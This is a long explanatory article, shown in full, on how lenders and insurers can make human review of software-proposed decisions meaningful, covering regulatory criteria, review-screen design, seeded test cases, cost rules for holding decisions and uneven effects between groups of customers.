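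Lenders have good reason to give the model any extra information that is routine and arrives in a standard form. If payslips predict repayment, software can read all of them at less cost than reviewers, who also get tired. The case is weaker for rare facts, such as photographs missing from an insurance claim or a couple whose income will recover when their parental leave ends. A programmer can add a rule for each of these, but only after someone has noticed it. As lenders feed more data into their models, reviewers will probably find fewer files in which they know something that isn't in the model's data.

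Reviewers are also unlikely to correct a mistake in the firm's own policy. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines. Some of the wrong Medicare Advantage refusals that federal inspectors found came from staff correctly applying their insurer's stricter criteria. A second reviewer with the same instructions would have refused the treatment again.

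## What must a reviewer know, see and be allowed to do?

Reviewers are most useful when they know something the software doesn't, and the firm largely determines whether they can learn it. A claims handler who sees only a proposed payment of £650 can't notice that photographs of a second carpet are missing. An underwriter who needs a manager's permission for every override will probably request few. Regulators and lawmakers have begun to set out what reviewers need, and their lists overlap considerably.

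### Five official lists

For UK firms, the fullest list of criteria for meaningful human involvement is in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under its five criteria, the reviewer should assess the decision when doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

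The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody has taken part in the unchecked decisions. The review must also happen before the firm applies the decision to the customer. A lender that relies on human review to keep its refusals outside the rules on automated decisions must therefore hold each refusal until someone has properly reviewed it.

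These criteria come from a draft, so firms should check them against the final version. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to publish final guidance that summer, and a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that the draft emphasises the reviewer's ability more than earlier guidance did.

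The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the lender or insurer that uses it. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, reverse an output and stop the system (Article 14). The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. The lender or insurer must choose competent overseers and give them training, authority and support (Article 26).

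California's privacy regulations have the shortest definition of human involvement. They require someone who knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover lending but not insurance. Many loan applications also fall outside the rules, because the state's privacy law exempts data governed by the main federal law on financial privacy.

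The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from academic research. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the decision, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm and not just clear the queue. The paper offers practical advice and states that it does not interpret the law.

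Mills argues that firms will need to do more than say that a person is "in the loop". They should be clear about what they expect the person to do, what information she receives, when she can intervene, how they record her challenges, and how escalation works.

| Requirement | ICO draft | AI Act | California | EDPS | Mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the system | Yes | Yes | How to use its output | Yes | Not in the five questions |
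| Sees the facts behind the proposal | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Firm must specify |
| Can change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firm must specify when |
| Acts before release | Yes | Not for each decision | Implied | Yes | Firm must specify |
| Has enough time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not in the five questions |
| Can override without penalty | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not in the five questions |
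| Leaves a record | Yes | System logs | Not stated | Reasons, in some cases | Yes |
| Can escalate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

The lists overlap most on authority to change the outcome. Only the EDPS also covers time and penalties, although a reviewer who has four minutes per file, or whose manager dislikes overrides, has little authority in practice. In an earlier post, however, the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ICO also warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had assessed its output.

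When a customer asks for a review after an automated decision, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises giving the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and requiring her to consider any new evidence from the customer. This leaves a gap when evidence never reached the system, which was the problem with the photographs in the burst-pipe claim. At a gate, the customer hasn't yet seen the decision and has no reason to send them again. California's phrase "any other information" covers this case better.

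### What to put on the screen

A good review screen makes it easy to check the software's proposed decision against the documents. Suppose the software proposes to refuse a loan because the applicant's monthly income has fallen from £2,100 to £1,400. The reviewer should be able to click on the £1,400 and open the payslip it came from. If the figure came from a credit file or bank feed, the screen should show the source and date.

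The screen also needs to list what is missing. A count such as "six photographs uploaded, three received by the model" would have revealed the fault in the burst-pipe claim. The software can also flag conflicts, for example when bank records don't match the income on the form. The EDPS recommends that systems alert a person to conflicts of this kind and show a confidence figure for each output. However, that figure can be high even when the debt belongs to someone else.

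Reasons for the proposal help the reviewer decide where to look, but they can also make a bad proposal more convincing. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. Similarly, in the FCA's experiment with credit decisions, members of the public who saw the exact decision rule were the least likely to notice that it had left out an applicant's income.

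A lender can reduce this risk by writing each reason as a fact the reviewer can check. From "Unpaid debt of £900, matched by name and date of birth but not address", she can see that the debt might be someone else's. A vaguer reason, such as "This applicant has a history of missed payments", could lead her to move on without checking.

Similar past cases can help reviewers treat people consistently, though none of the five lists includes them. The lender should choose the cases by facts such as type of income and size of loan, because cases with the same score would mostly repeat the model's assessment. It should also show how each case turned out, because a reviewer who sees eight earlier refusals by colleagues and no repayment records can't tell whether those refusals were right.

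The EDPS warns that even the colours used to display a decision can push a reviewer towards accepting it too quickly. A large green "confirm" button beside a small grey "other options" link is an obvious design to avoid. Too much information is also a problem, so the screen might open with the disputed facts and keep the rest of the file one click away.

### Authority, time and blame

The reviewer must be able to agree, change the outcome, ask the customer for a document, or pass the file to someone more senior. These options should take roughly the same effort. Suppose agreeing takes 15 minutes, while overriding takes 45 because it requires a long form and a manager's signature. If the firm judges reviewers by files closed, each override puts the reviewer two files behind. The firm could judge them by hours worked instead, and ask for a short written reason whether the reviewer agrees or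 disagrees.

Formal authority to override an algorithm can be hard to use in practice, as Poland's public employment service shows. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

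Targets did similar damage in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with welfare claims to identify supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Their performance targets rewarded volume more than accuracy.

A firm can protect reviewers from blame and still hold them responsible for careless work. It should judge an override by the information the reviewer had at the time and whether she checked it, not by whether the loan was repaid. Even if she correctly identifies applicants with only a 6% chance of default, about one in 17 will default, so a default alone doesn't show that she made a mistake.

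How long a review takes depends on the question. A reviewer can usually tell within a minute whether a payslip has the applicant's name on it, but may need to make a phone call to decide whether a fall in pay is temporary. Setting the same time limit for every file therefore tends to cut short the reviews where a person has the most to add.

Escalation should cover faults in the system as well as hard cases. A reviewer who can't resolve a file passes it to a senior colleague. But if, for example, three files in a week are missing photographs, someone also needs to tell the team that runs the software, and that team needs the power to stop automatic payments until it has found the cause. According to National Law Review, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, which left no clear route for raising problems.

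Training should include examples of the system's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced such failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. A new claims handler could review 20 old files in which the software made a known mistake, then learn which mistakes she missed. This would probably teach her more than a presentation about the model's average accuracy.

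### Should the reviewer decide before seeing the proposal?

A screen can show the software's proposal at once, or hide it until the reviewer has recorded her own view. If the claims handler sees the proposed £650 first, she may look for reasons why it is right. Having to work out the payment herself means she will count the damaged carpets before she sees the software's figure.

Evidence from medicine shows that seeing the system's proposal first can mislead a reviewer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In some radiology departments, clinicians now form an initial judgement before they see the system's suggestion.

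The evidence that this order solves the problem is weaker. In one of the loan experiments described earlier, participants relied too much on the AI's advice even though they had first decided alone. The Colombian bank's committees are more hopeful evidence, because they worked harder when they were due to see a score after giving their first opinion. The bankers in the European Commission's experiment also showed that an early proposal doesn't always sway people.

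Recording a first judgement has a more certain benefit, because it lets the firm see when reviewers abandon their own view for the software's. In an invented example, reviewers record first judgements on 1,000 cases that the software proposes to refuse, and 150 of those judgements differ from the software's. After seeing the proposals, the reviewers keep only 20 of the 150. An ordinary log would show an override rate of 2%. Recording first judgements as well shows that reviewers changed their minds 130 times, and an auditor can read those files to find out how often they should have kept their first judgement.

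This method takes longer and suits some questions better than others. A handler can work out what a policy should pay, but few underwriters can estimate a 14% chance of default from a file. The EDPS notes that people often have no natural baseline for judging a credit score. A lender could instead ask the reviewer to settle the facts first, such as the applicant's current income and whether a disputed debt is hers, and then show the reviewer the proposal.

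A firm can also have two people review the same file independently, a version of what the EDPS calls the *four-eyes principle*. The result depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose 80 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and each reviewer catches the usual 60% of wrong proposals and spoils the usual 5% of correct ones. A single reviewer leaves 78 wrong decisions. If either of two reviewers can override alone, they catch more errors but spoil far more correct proposals, leaving just over 100 wrong decisions. If both must agree to override, about 54 decisions are wrong.

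That calculation assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two people looking at the same misleading screen will often miss the same thing, so the real gain would be smaller, and the firm has to pay for two reviews of each decision. If missing an error harms customers much more than overriding a correct decision, the firm may still prefer to let either reviewer override.

### When a language model prepares the file

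Reviewers increasingly read summaries written by a language model, which can condense 40 pages of bank statements, payslips and emails into a paragraph. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) reports that the FCA found in its work on consumer uses that these models had strong potential to simplify complex information, but that checking their output required both human judgement and automated tools.

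Omissions are harder to find than false statements. Suppose the applicant whose income fell to £1,400 has sent a letter from her employer confirming that she returns to full pay on 1 April. The summary reads: "Monthly income fell from £2,100 to £1,400 in January. Rent is £750. The applicant has no missed payments." Every sentence is true, so a reviewer could check each one against the documents and still not learn about the letter.

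Links from the summary to its sources help her catch invented facts but don't solve this problem, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. She needs to start from the documents. Ordinary software can use the upload records to list every file the customer sent and mark those the summary doesn't mention. Here it would mark a letter from an employer. The screen should also show in full anything the customer wrote, since a two-line note about parental leave may matter more than all the bank statements.

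A marked list won't catch every omission. The model might cite the letter for the employer's name but leave out the return date. For a proposed refusal, the lender could also require the model to fill in fixed fields, such as "expected change in income", with a page reference or the words "not found". The reviewer would then check the documents whenever an important field was marked "not found".

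The risk is greater if the same model both summarises the file and proposes the decision. If it overlooks the letter, the summary will support the refusal, and the reviewer will see two pieces of evidence that seem to agree but share the same mistake. Using a different model for the summary might help, though both models could overlook an awkwardly worded letter.

The lender should test summaries separately from reviewers. It could take 200 old files, each containing one fact that staff agree should change the outcome, and count how many summaries leave that fact out. If six do, the omission rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The test should pay particular attention to vulnerable customers. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA has warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot signs of vulnerability without testing and safeguards.

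### What an override rate can't show

How often reviewers change the outcome, which many firms will look at first, can't show on its own whether reviewers are judging cases for themselves. An outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this might reflect justified trust, but says it also raises doubts about whether officers were using their own judgement.

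With *e*, *c* and *s* again standing for the share of proposals that are wrong, the catch rate and the spoil rate,

*override rate* = *c* × *e* + *s* × (1 − *e*)

One override rate can therefore describe very different reviewers. The table shows three ways to get 2%.

| Proposals that are wrong | Catch rate | Spoil rate | Override rate | Wrong decisions released per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
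| 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% | 80 |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 116 |

The reviewers in the first row are perfect. Those in the second miss four errors in five, and those in the third change files at random and leave customers worse off than the software alone would. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the three groups apart. Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, since reviewers could meet it by changing more files at random.

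The ICO advises firms to analyse the results of reviews that customers request, because regular changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. For the same reason, firms can analyse the overrides that reviewers make before decisions reach the customer, grouping them by cause.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

A firm can measure the catch rate directly by placing seeded cases, test files with known errors, in the queue. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives

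0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

or roughly 46% to 74%. That is wide, but it is enough to rule out all three rows of the table. With 200 seeded cases and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

The firm can then estimate how often the software is wrong. If reviewers override 2% of all proposals, catch 60% of the wrong ones and never override a correct one, about 3.3% of proposals are wrong. If they instead override 1% of correct proposals, the estimate falls to about 1.7%. The firm therefore also needs test files with correct proposals, both to measure how often reviewers override them and to prevent a reviewer who overrides everything from getting a perfect score.

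The test files should contain the kinds of error that the software makes. The firm can take closed cases in which an appeal or audit found a mistake, change the names and other identifying details, and restore the original error. Absurd mistakes, such as a monthly income of £1 million, would inflate the catch rate.

The average can also hide an important weakness. Suppose 25 of the 50 seeded cases contain a false figure and 25 lack a document. If reviewers catch 23 of the first kind and 7 of the second, they have still caught 30 in total, but they check the information on the screen well and often fail to notice when a document is missing. A list of missing documents would probably help them more than general advice to be careful.

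Fifty cases are too few to rank individual reviewers, because a team of six would get only about eight each. A reviewer who catches five of her eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 86%. The firm can use a missed case to show her what she overlooked, but it shouldn't base her bonus on it. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which files are tests.

### Rare errors and tired reviewers

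When software is usually right, reviewers get little practice at finding mistakes. If 1% of proposals are wrong and a reviewer handles 20 files a day, she gets about one wrong proposal a week. The EDPS points out that people become less vigilant when failures are rare.

Airport security responds to this problem with Threat Image Projection. At unpredictable moments, the X-ray machine adds a fictional weapon or other threat to the image of a bag. The screener has to react and immediately learns whether she caught it. Seeded faulty proposals can work the same way. One a day would raise the share of faulty proposals that this reviewer sees from 1% to nearly 6%.

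A reviewer who expects more errors may start to find them in correct files, so the firm should watch the spoil rate as it adds test cases. The tests also keep reviewers alert, so if the firm stops testing after a good result, it can't assume that the catch rate will last.

Fatigue and quotas can lower the catch rate without changing the override rate much, because most files are correct. The firm can check for this by comparing catch rates on seeded cases between the first and last hours of a shift, or between quiet and busy days. If reviewers catch 70% of errors in the morning and 45% in the late afternoon, a break or a change of task may help. The firm would need about 60 seeded cases in each period to be reasonably sure that a gap of that size was not due to chance.

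### Keeping tests out of the customer's way

Seeded cases take up reviewers' time, so real customers may wait longer. The team of six in the earlier queue example received 120 files a day and could finish 126. Five seeded cases a day would leave room for only one more file and raise the long-run average wait from about an hour to nearly seven hours. With seven reviewers, the wait would rise from 8 minutes to about 11. The firm therefore needs to include seeded cases when it decides how many reviewers to employ.

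The firm can also release a seeded case only when no customer is waiting. But reviewers would then be tested only when they are least rushed, so the firm would overestimate how well they perform under pressure. A better compromise is to run most tests in quiet periods and a few in busy ones, when an extra reviewer is on duty.

Test files should be copies of closed cases. If the firm put a false proposal on a live application, a reviewer who missed it could send a real person the wrong decision, and a second check would add to that person's wait. The system also has to stop the copies from triggering letters, payments or new searches of anyone's credit file. It should leave them out of the ordinary override figures, where 50 test cases could outnumber the genuine corrections.

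## Which decisions should be held?

Reviewers have time to check only some of a firm's decisions, so the firm has to choose which to hold. Holding a decision is worthwhile when it has a fair chance of being wrong, the reviewer is likely to correct it, and the correction matters enough to justify the wait.

### A rule for a single case

A firm that wants to put these conditions into numbers can hold a proposed decision if

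*q* × *r* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *s* × *M* > *c* + *d*

Here *q* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *r* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss that a correction avoids. The spoil rate is *s*, and *M* is the loss when a reviewer wrongly changes a right decision. The review costs *c* and the delay costs *d*. (Earlier formulas used *c* for the catch rate and *e* for the share of wrong proposals.)

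Suppose, for illustration, that *r* = 0.5, *s* = 0.05, *L* = *M* = £300, *c* = £10 and *d* = £5. If *q* is 0.20, corrections are worth £30 on average and spoiled decisions cost £12. After subtracting £15 for the review and the delay, the hold gains £3. If *q* is 0.03, corrections are worth only £4.50 and spoiled decisions cost £14.55, so the hold loses about £10 before the costs of review and delay, and about £25 in total.

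The two sides are equal when

*q* = (*c* + *d* + *sM*) / (*rL* + *sM*) = 30 / 165 ≈ 0.18

If the catch rate *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the £3 gain at *q* = 0.20 becomes a £3 loss, so a firm that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether a case like this is worth holding.

If *L* and *M* both rise to £30,000, the break-even point falls only to about 9%. It stays there however much larger the sums become, because below that level these reviewers spoil more decisions than they correct. A high-value case with a lower *q* is worth holding only if a missed error costs more than a spoiled decision, or if the firm can find better reviewers.

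A lender has to estimate *q* from audits of similar files, because *q* isn't the chance of default. Suppose it audits 200 refusals, each based on a debt that matched the applicant's name but not her address, and finds that 50 were wrong. For such files *q* is about 25%, and each hold gains about £11.

### Counting the customer's loss

The break-even point depends on whose losses the firm counts. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the lender £100 in lost profit and the applicant £200, and delay costs the applicant £5. If a reviewer wrongly approves a loan, the lender bears the whole £300. A lender that counted only its own losses would set *L* at £100 and *d* at zero, and would hold a refusal only if *q* exceeded 38%. It would release refusals with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, although holding them would be better for the lender and its applicants combined.

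Including the customer's loss in the calculation can also favour releasing the decision. If waiting costs her £50 instead of £5, the break-even point for holding it rises from 18% to 45%.

Insurance claims need more care, because money that a customer wrongly loses stays with the insurer. In the burst-pipe case, the software would have underpaid the customer by £500. The insurer should count that £500 as a loss, along with any harm to her from being without the money. If it counted only its own money, it would treat the correction as a cost, and if it added her loss to its own gain, it would get zero. UK firms have a legal reason to count the customer's loss, since the Consumer Duty requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

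### Comparing the selection rules

Few firms can estimate *q* for every file, so most will use simpler rules.

| What the firm holds | Where the rule helps most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | New software with an unknown error rate | No type of case, but reviewers spoil many right decisions |
| Adverse decisions only | Wrong refusals and underpaid claims | Approvals of loans that customers can't afford |
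| The refer band only | Close decisions that one new fact could change | False data that moves a score far from the cut-off |
| Large or irreversible cases | Lost house purchases and delayed treatment | Small sums that matter to poorer customers, and small errors repeated thousands of times |
| Signs of vulnerability | Customers whom a mistake would hurt most | People who haven't disclosed a difficulty |
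| Unusual inputs | Circumstances that were rare in the training data | Wrong data that looks ordinary |
| A random sample | Measuring how often the software is wrong | Nearly every individual error |

The earlier refer-band example gives a rough comparison of three of these groups. Of the software's 10,000 proposals, 510 were wrong: 300 of the 2,000 in the band, 100 of the 2,500 automatic refusals, and 110 of the 5,500 automatic approvals. With the illustrative inputs above, holding everything would lose about £22 per file, and holding all the automatic refusals would lose about £23. Holding the band would lose about £5 per file, because 15% of its proposals are wrong and holding breaks even at 18%.

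The lender could do better by holding only the files that carry a warning sign, such as an income that conflicts with bank records, whether or not they fall in the band.

Holding only adverse decisions may also make reviewers less accurate, because nearly every case they see would be of the same kind. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. The researchers suspect that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves after repeatedly giving the same answer. A reviewer whose queue consists of refusals, almost all of them right, might similarly begin to overturn some without good reason. The participants were members of the public who got no feedback, so trained underwriters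 may be less affected. The researchers suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, which would cost a lender almost nothing.

Vulnerability usually raises *L* more than *q*. If a wrong refusal would cost a customer £900 instead of £300, the break-even point falls from 18% to about 6%. But a vulnerable customer may also suffer more from waiting, and if *d* rises from £5 to £20, the break-even point rises to nearly 10%. A firm should therefore hold the file of a customer flagged as vulnerable only when a reviewer could change the outcome or arrange help.

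Software can flag unusual inputs, but not reliably. *CCD* (2026) compared 17 methods for detecting unfamiliar cases in 14 tables of data. Given one unfamiliar case and one ordinary case, the best method ranked the unfamiliar one as stranger about 82% of the time. A method can miss unfamiliar cases or flag ordinary ones, and limiting one of these error rates to 5% left the other at about 50%. A lender would therefore either miss many unfamiliar cases or fill the review queue with ordinary ones.

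Holding a random sample for review corrects few errors but lets the firm check its other rules. If 5% of all proposals are wrong, a careful audit of 300 random files would estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points. The firm could then see whether the files it normally releases contain a type of error that no other rule catches.

### The reject option

Computer scientists have studied a similar choice for decades. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, software that sorts cases into categories, should decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) explains that under *Chow's rule*, the software declines if the expected loss from its best answer is at least as large as the loss from declining.

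When there are two possible outcomes and both kinds of error are equally bad, this produces something like a refer band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the case where passing on a file is a fifth as bad as making an error. The software then decides the file itself if the probability of either outcome is above 80%, and passes it on if both probabilities are between 20% and 80%.

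Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to referring a case to a reviewer, whatever the reviewer then does. The rule for holding decisions reduces to Chow's if reviewers are perfect, with *r* = 1 and *s* = 0. A decision should then be held if *q* × *L* > *c* + *d*, and with the illustrative inputs the break-even point falls from 18% to 5%. A firm that used Chow's rule with ordinary reviewers would therefore hold many decisions that it should release.

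The mistake is especially large in credit, because even an excellent reviewer can't know who will default. In the refer-band example, the lender loses £3,600 on a default and forgoes £400 by refusing a good borrower. If a £15 review could identify defaulters with certainty, the lender should review everyone whose chance of default is between about 0.4% and 96%. That range covers every score in the earlier table, including those the lender approved automatically.

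Chow also assumed that the software's probabilities are accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of these methods, calls the rule inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as credit scores always are. A lender can reduce the problem by setting the limits of its band from the errors that audits find at each score instead of from the model's probabilities.

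### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, the decision to pass on a case depends partly on who will review it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from the rule that, if all errors are equally serious and review is free, the software should pass on a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of being right about a file and a reviewer would have a 65% chance. Passing on the file would make a mistake more likely, even though the software is unsure. On another file, the software might have a 95% chance and a reviewer who can phone the employer a 98% chance, so review could help even though the software is fairly sure.

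Mozannar and Sontag also train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can specialise in cases that people handle badly. In their invented example, the data contain two groups, and the expert judges one of them perfectly. A simple model trained on both groups may fit neither. Joint training lets the model fit the group that the expert can't judge and leave the other to the expert.

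That specialisation could be a weakness in practice. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a jointly trained model will do worst on the cases it normally passes to reviewers. If half the reviewers are off sick, the firm may have to rely on the model for those cases.

Dividing cases well between people and software can produce fewer errors than using either alone. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examined the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the eye. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm working alone had an error rate of 4%. Giving some photographs to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the rate to about 3.5%. Part of the improvement came from having more doctors look at each remaining photograph.

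The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs. Reviewing such cases adds nothing, even if the firm considers a machine's mistake far worse than a person's. This is a good argument against holding every decision. However, the researchers could compare both the doctors and the algorithm with an agreed diagnosis. A lender has no equivalent for most of the people it refuses, so it will find it harder to learn which cases its reviewers handle better than its algorithm.

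### When reviewers are scarce

The rule for a single case assumes that a reviewer is available. If 200 files pass the test but the team can review only 120, the firm should start with the files where review gains the most per minute. A 10-minute review that gains £12 should come before a 40-minute review that gains £20.

Alves and colleagues built a system that does this for a batch of cases. One model estimates the chance that the software is right about each case, and a second estimates the chance that each member of staff would be right. An optimisation program then assigns the cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. They tested the system on a million artificial applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. The system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% and clearly beat the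 main rival method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

These results come from fraud detection with invented staff, so a lender can't expect the same saving. Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate would then look worse than the other analysts'. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases to make the comparison fairer.

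Each hold also makes other customers wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a rule that the software sends a case to a reviewer only if the expected cost of the software's error exceeds the cost of review plus the added cost of a longer queue. The threshold therefore changes with the backlog, so a file that is normally worth holding may not be when reviewers are busy.

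Holding a file can also delay other customers, so the total added delay can be much larger than one customer's own wait. In the earlier queue example, with 120 held files a day, holding one more file each day would eventually add about 29 hours a day to customers' combined waiting time with six reviewers, but little more than one hour with seven. A firm with an overloaded team should include the total added delay in *d*.

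Saketos and colleagues also address missing information, because in their model a firm learns whether the software was right only when an expert reviews the case. Suppose 20% of one type of refusal are wrong, but the first five that a lender reviews happen to be right, as they would about a third of the time. If the lender then stops holding that type, it may never discover its mistake. Their method avoids this by assuming that the software is unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions. They also assumed that experts are always right, so a lender would have to allow for its reviewers' errors.

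### Errors made with high confidence

Every method that looks for uncertain predictions misses errors that the software makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls these *unknown unknowns*. Its example is a model that saw no white dogs in training and confidently labels one a cat. Nothing in the model's output shows that the picture is unfamiliar. Some common neural networks can become overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, according to *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024).

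In credit, a good model can make such an error when its data is wrong. Suppose an applicant should score 640, but a stranger's debt on her record lowers her score to 540. Using the figures from the earlier example, her estimated chance of default would rise from 2.7% to 47%, and the lender's expected profit of £292 would become an expected loss of about £1,480. The refusal looks far clearer than one at 590, so confidence-based selection would release it without review.

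A lender has to find these errors with information from outside the score. It can compare the address on a debt with the applicant's past addresses, or check whether two credit reference agencies report the same debt. It can also study successful appeals to find types of file that often contain mistakes. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns* describes a method that divides the search between areas where it has already found confident errors and areas it hasn't yet searched. A lender could split its audits the same way, for example with half going to automatic refusals that involve debts with mismatched addresses and half to other automatic refusals.

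### Unequal effects between groups

Confident errors may be more common for some groups of customers than for others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. Across five image and text datasets, raising the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate on average but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups.

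In one test, models judged how pairs of sentences were related. When they answered half the questions instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In another test, on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the models answered fewer questions. The worst-served groups had unusually many high-confidence errors, which the confidence threshold didn't remove.

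The same thing could happen with a refer band. Suppose software makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 decisions about one group and 120 in 1,000 about another. In the first group 60 of the mistakes fall inside the band, but in the second only 30 do. If reviewers correct half of the mistakes in the band, 50 remain in the first group and 105 in the second. Review has reduced mistakes in both groups but widened the gap between them from 40 to 55.

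Jones and colleagues show that lenders face a risk, but not how large it is, because none of the five datasets concerned credit. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) also found that letting models abstain reduced errors without making outcomes more equal between groups, as the difference sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. When Jones and colleagues first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining helped all the groups. This training requires data on group membership, which lenders may not have.

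A lender can also harm a group by holding its members' files too often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstaining when a model's confidence is low disproportionately affects small subgroups. In lending, *Unequal Uncertainty* predicts that applicants from groups with little credit data will go to manual review more often. They would then wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. The paper argues that this difference in treatment can count as a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

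*Unequal Uncertainty* compares hiding an uncertain prediction from the reviewer with showing it beside a warning. It finds the warning easier to defend legally, because all applicants then get a decision informed by the model, but leaves open whether decisions would improve. Hiding the prediction only until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement might partly address the legal concern, because she would still see it before making her final decision.

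The lender should compare groups of applicants on how often it holds their files, how long those files wait, and how many errors remain in the decisions it releases. If it checked only the held files, it could miss a group whose wrong refusals rarely reach a reviewer.

### Four cases

The table applies the rule to four decisions, with a catch rate of 50% and a spoil rate of 5% for each. The inputs are illustrative, and all sums are in pounds for easier comparison.

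| Proposed decision | *q* | *L* | *M* | *c* | *d* | Result of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an urgent £400 loan, two-day wait | 20% | £700 | £300 | £10 | £72 | −£24 |
| Approve the same loan, same-day review | 20% | £700 | £300 | £10 | £5 | +£43 |
| Refuse a mortgage | 8% | £4,000 | £1,500 | £40 | £20 | +£31 |
| Reduce a motor claim, whole payment held | 20% | £500 | £400 | £10 | £30 | −£6 |
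| Reduce the same claim, only the disputed part held | 20% | £500 | £400 | £10 | £2 | +£22 |
| Refuse health treatment | 13% | £5,000 | £2,000 | £30 | £50 | +£158 |

The lender held the small, urgent loan for car repairs because the applicant's pay had fallen. A two-day wait costs such applicants an average of £72 if 40% of them each lose £180 in wages. The hold is worthwhile only if a reviewer can open the file the same day.

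A UK lender must still assess affordability even when its reviewers are slow. If the applicant can upload her latest payslip and the software can assess it properly, the lender may be able to decide within minutes, without holding the decision for review.

Only 8% of the proposed mortgage refusals are wrong, which is below the 9% limit for cases where *L* and *M* are equal. Holding them is still worthwhile because the risk of losing a house makes *L* much larger than *M*.

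The result depends heavily on *M*. If a wrongly approved borrower might later lose her home, *M* could be £5,000, and the hold would lose £130. The lender could then let reviewers overturn a refusal only when a document proves that a fact was wrong. If that reduced the spoil rate to 1% without lowering the catch rate, the hold would gain £54.

An EU lender that doesn't qualify for an exception to the GDPR's prohibition must have a person take a real part in every decision, however small *q* is.

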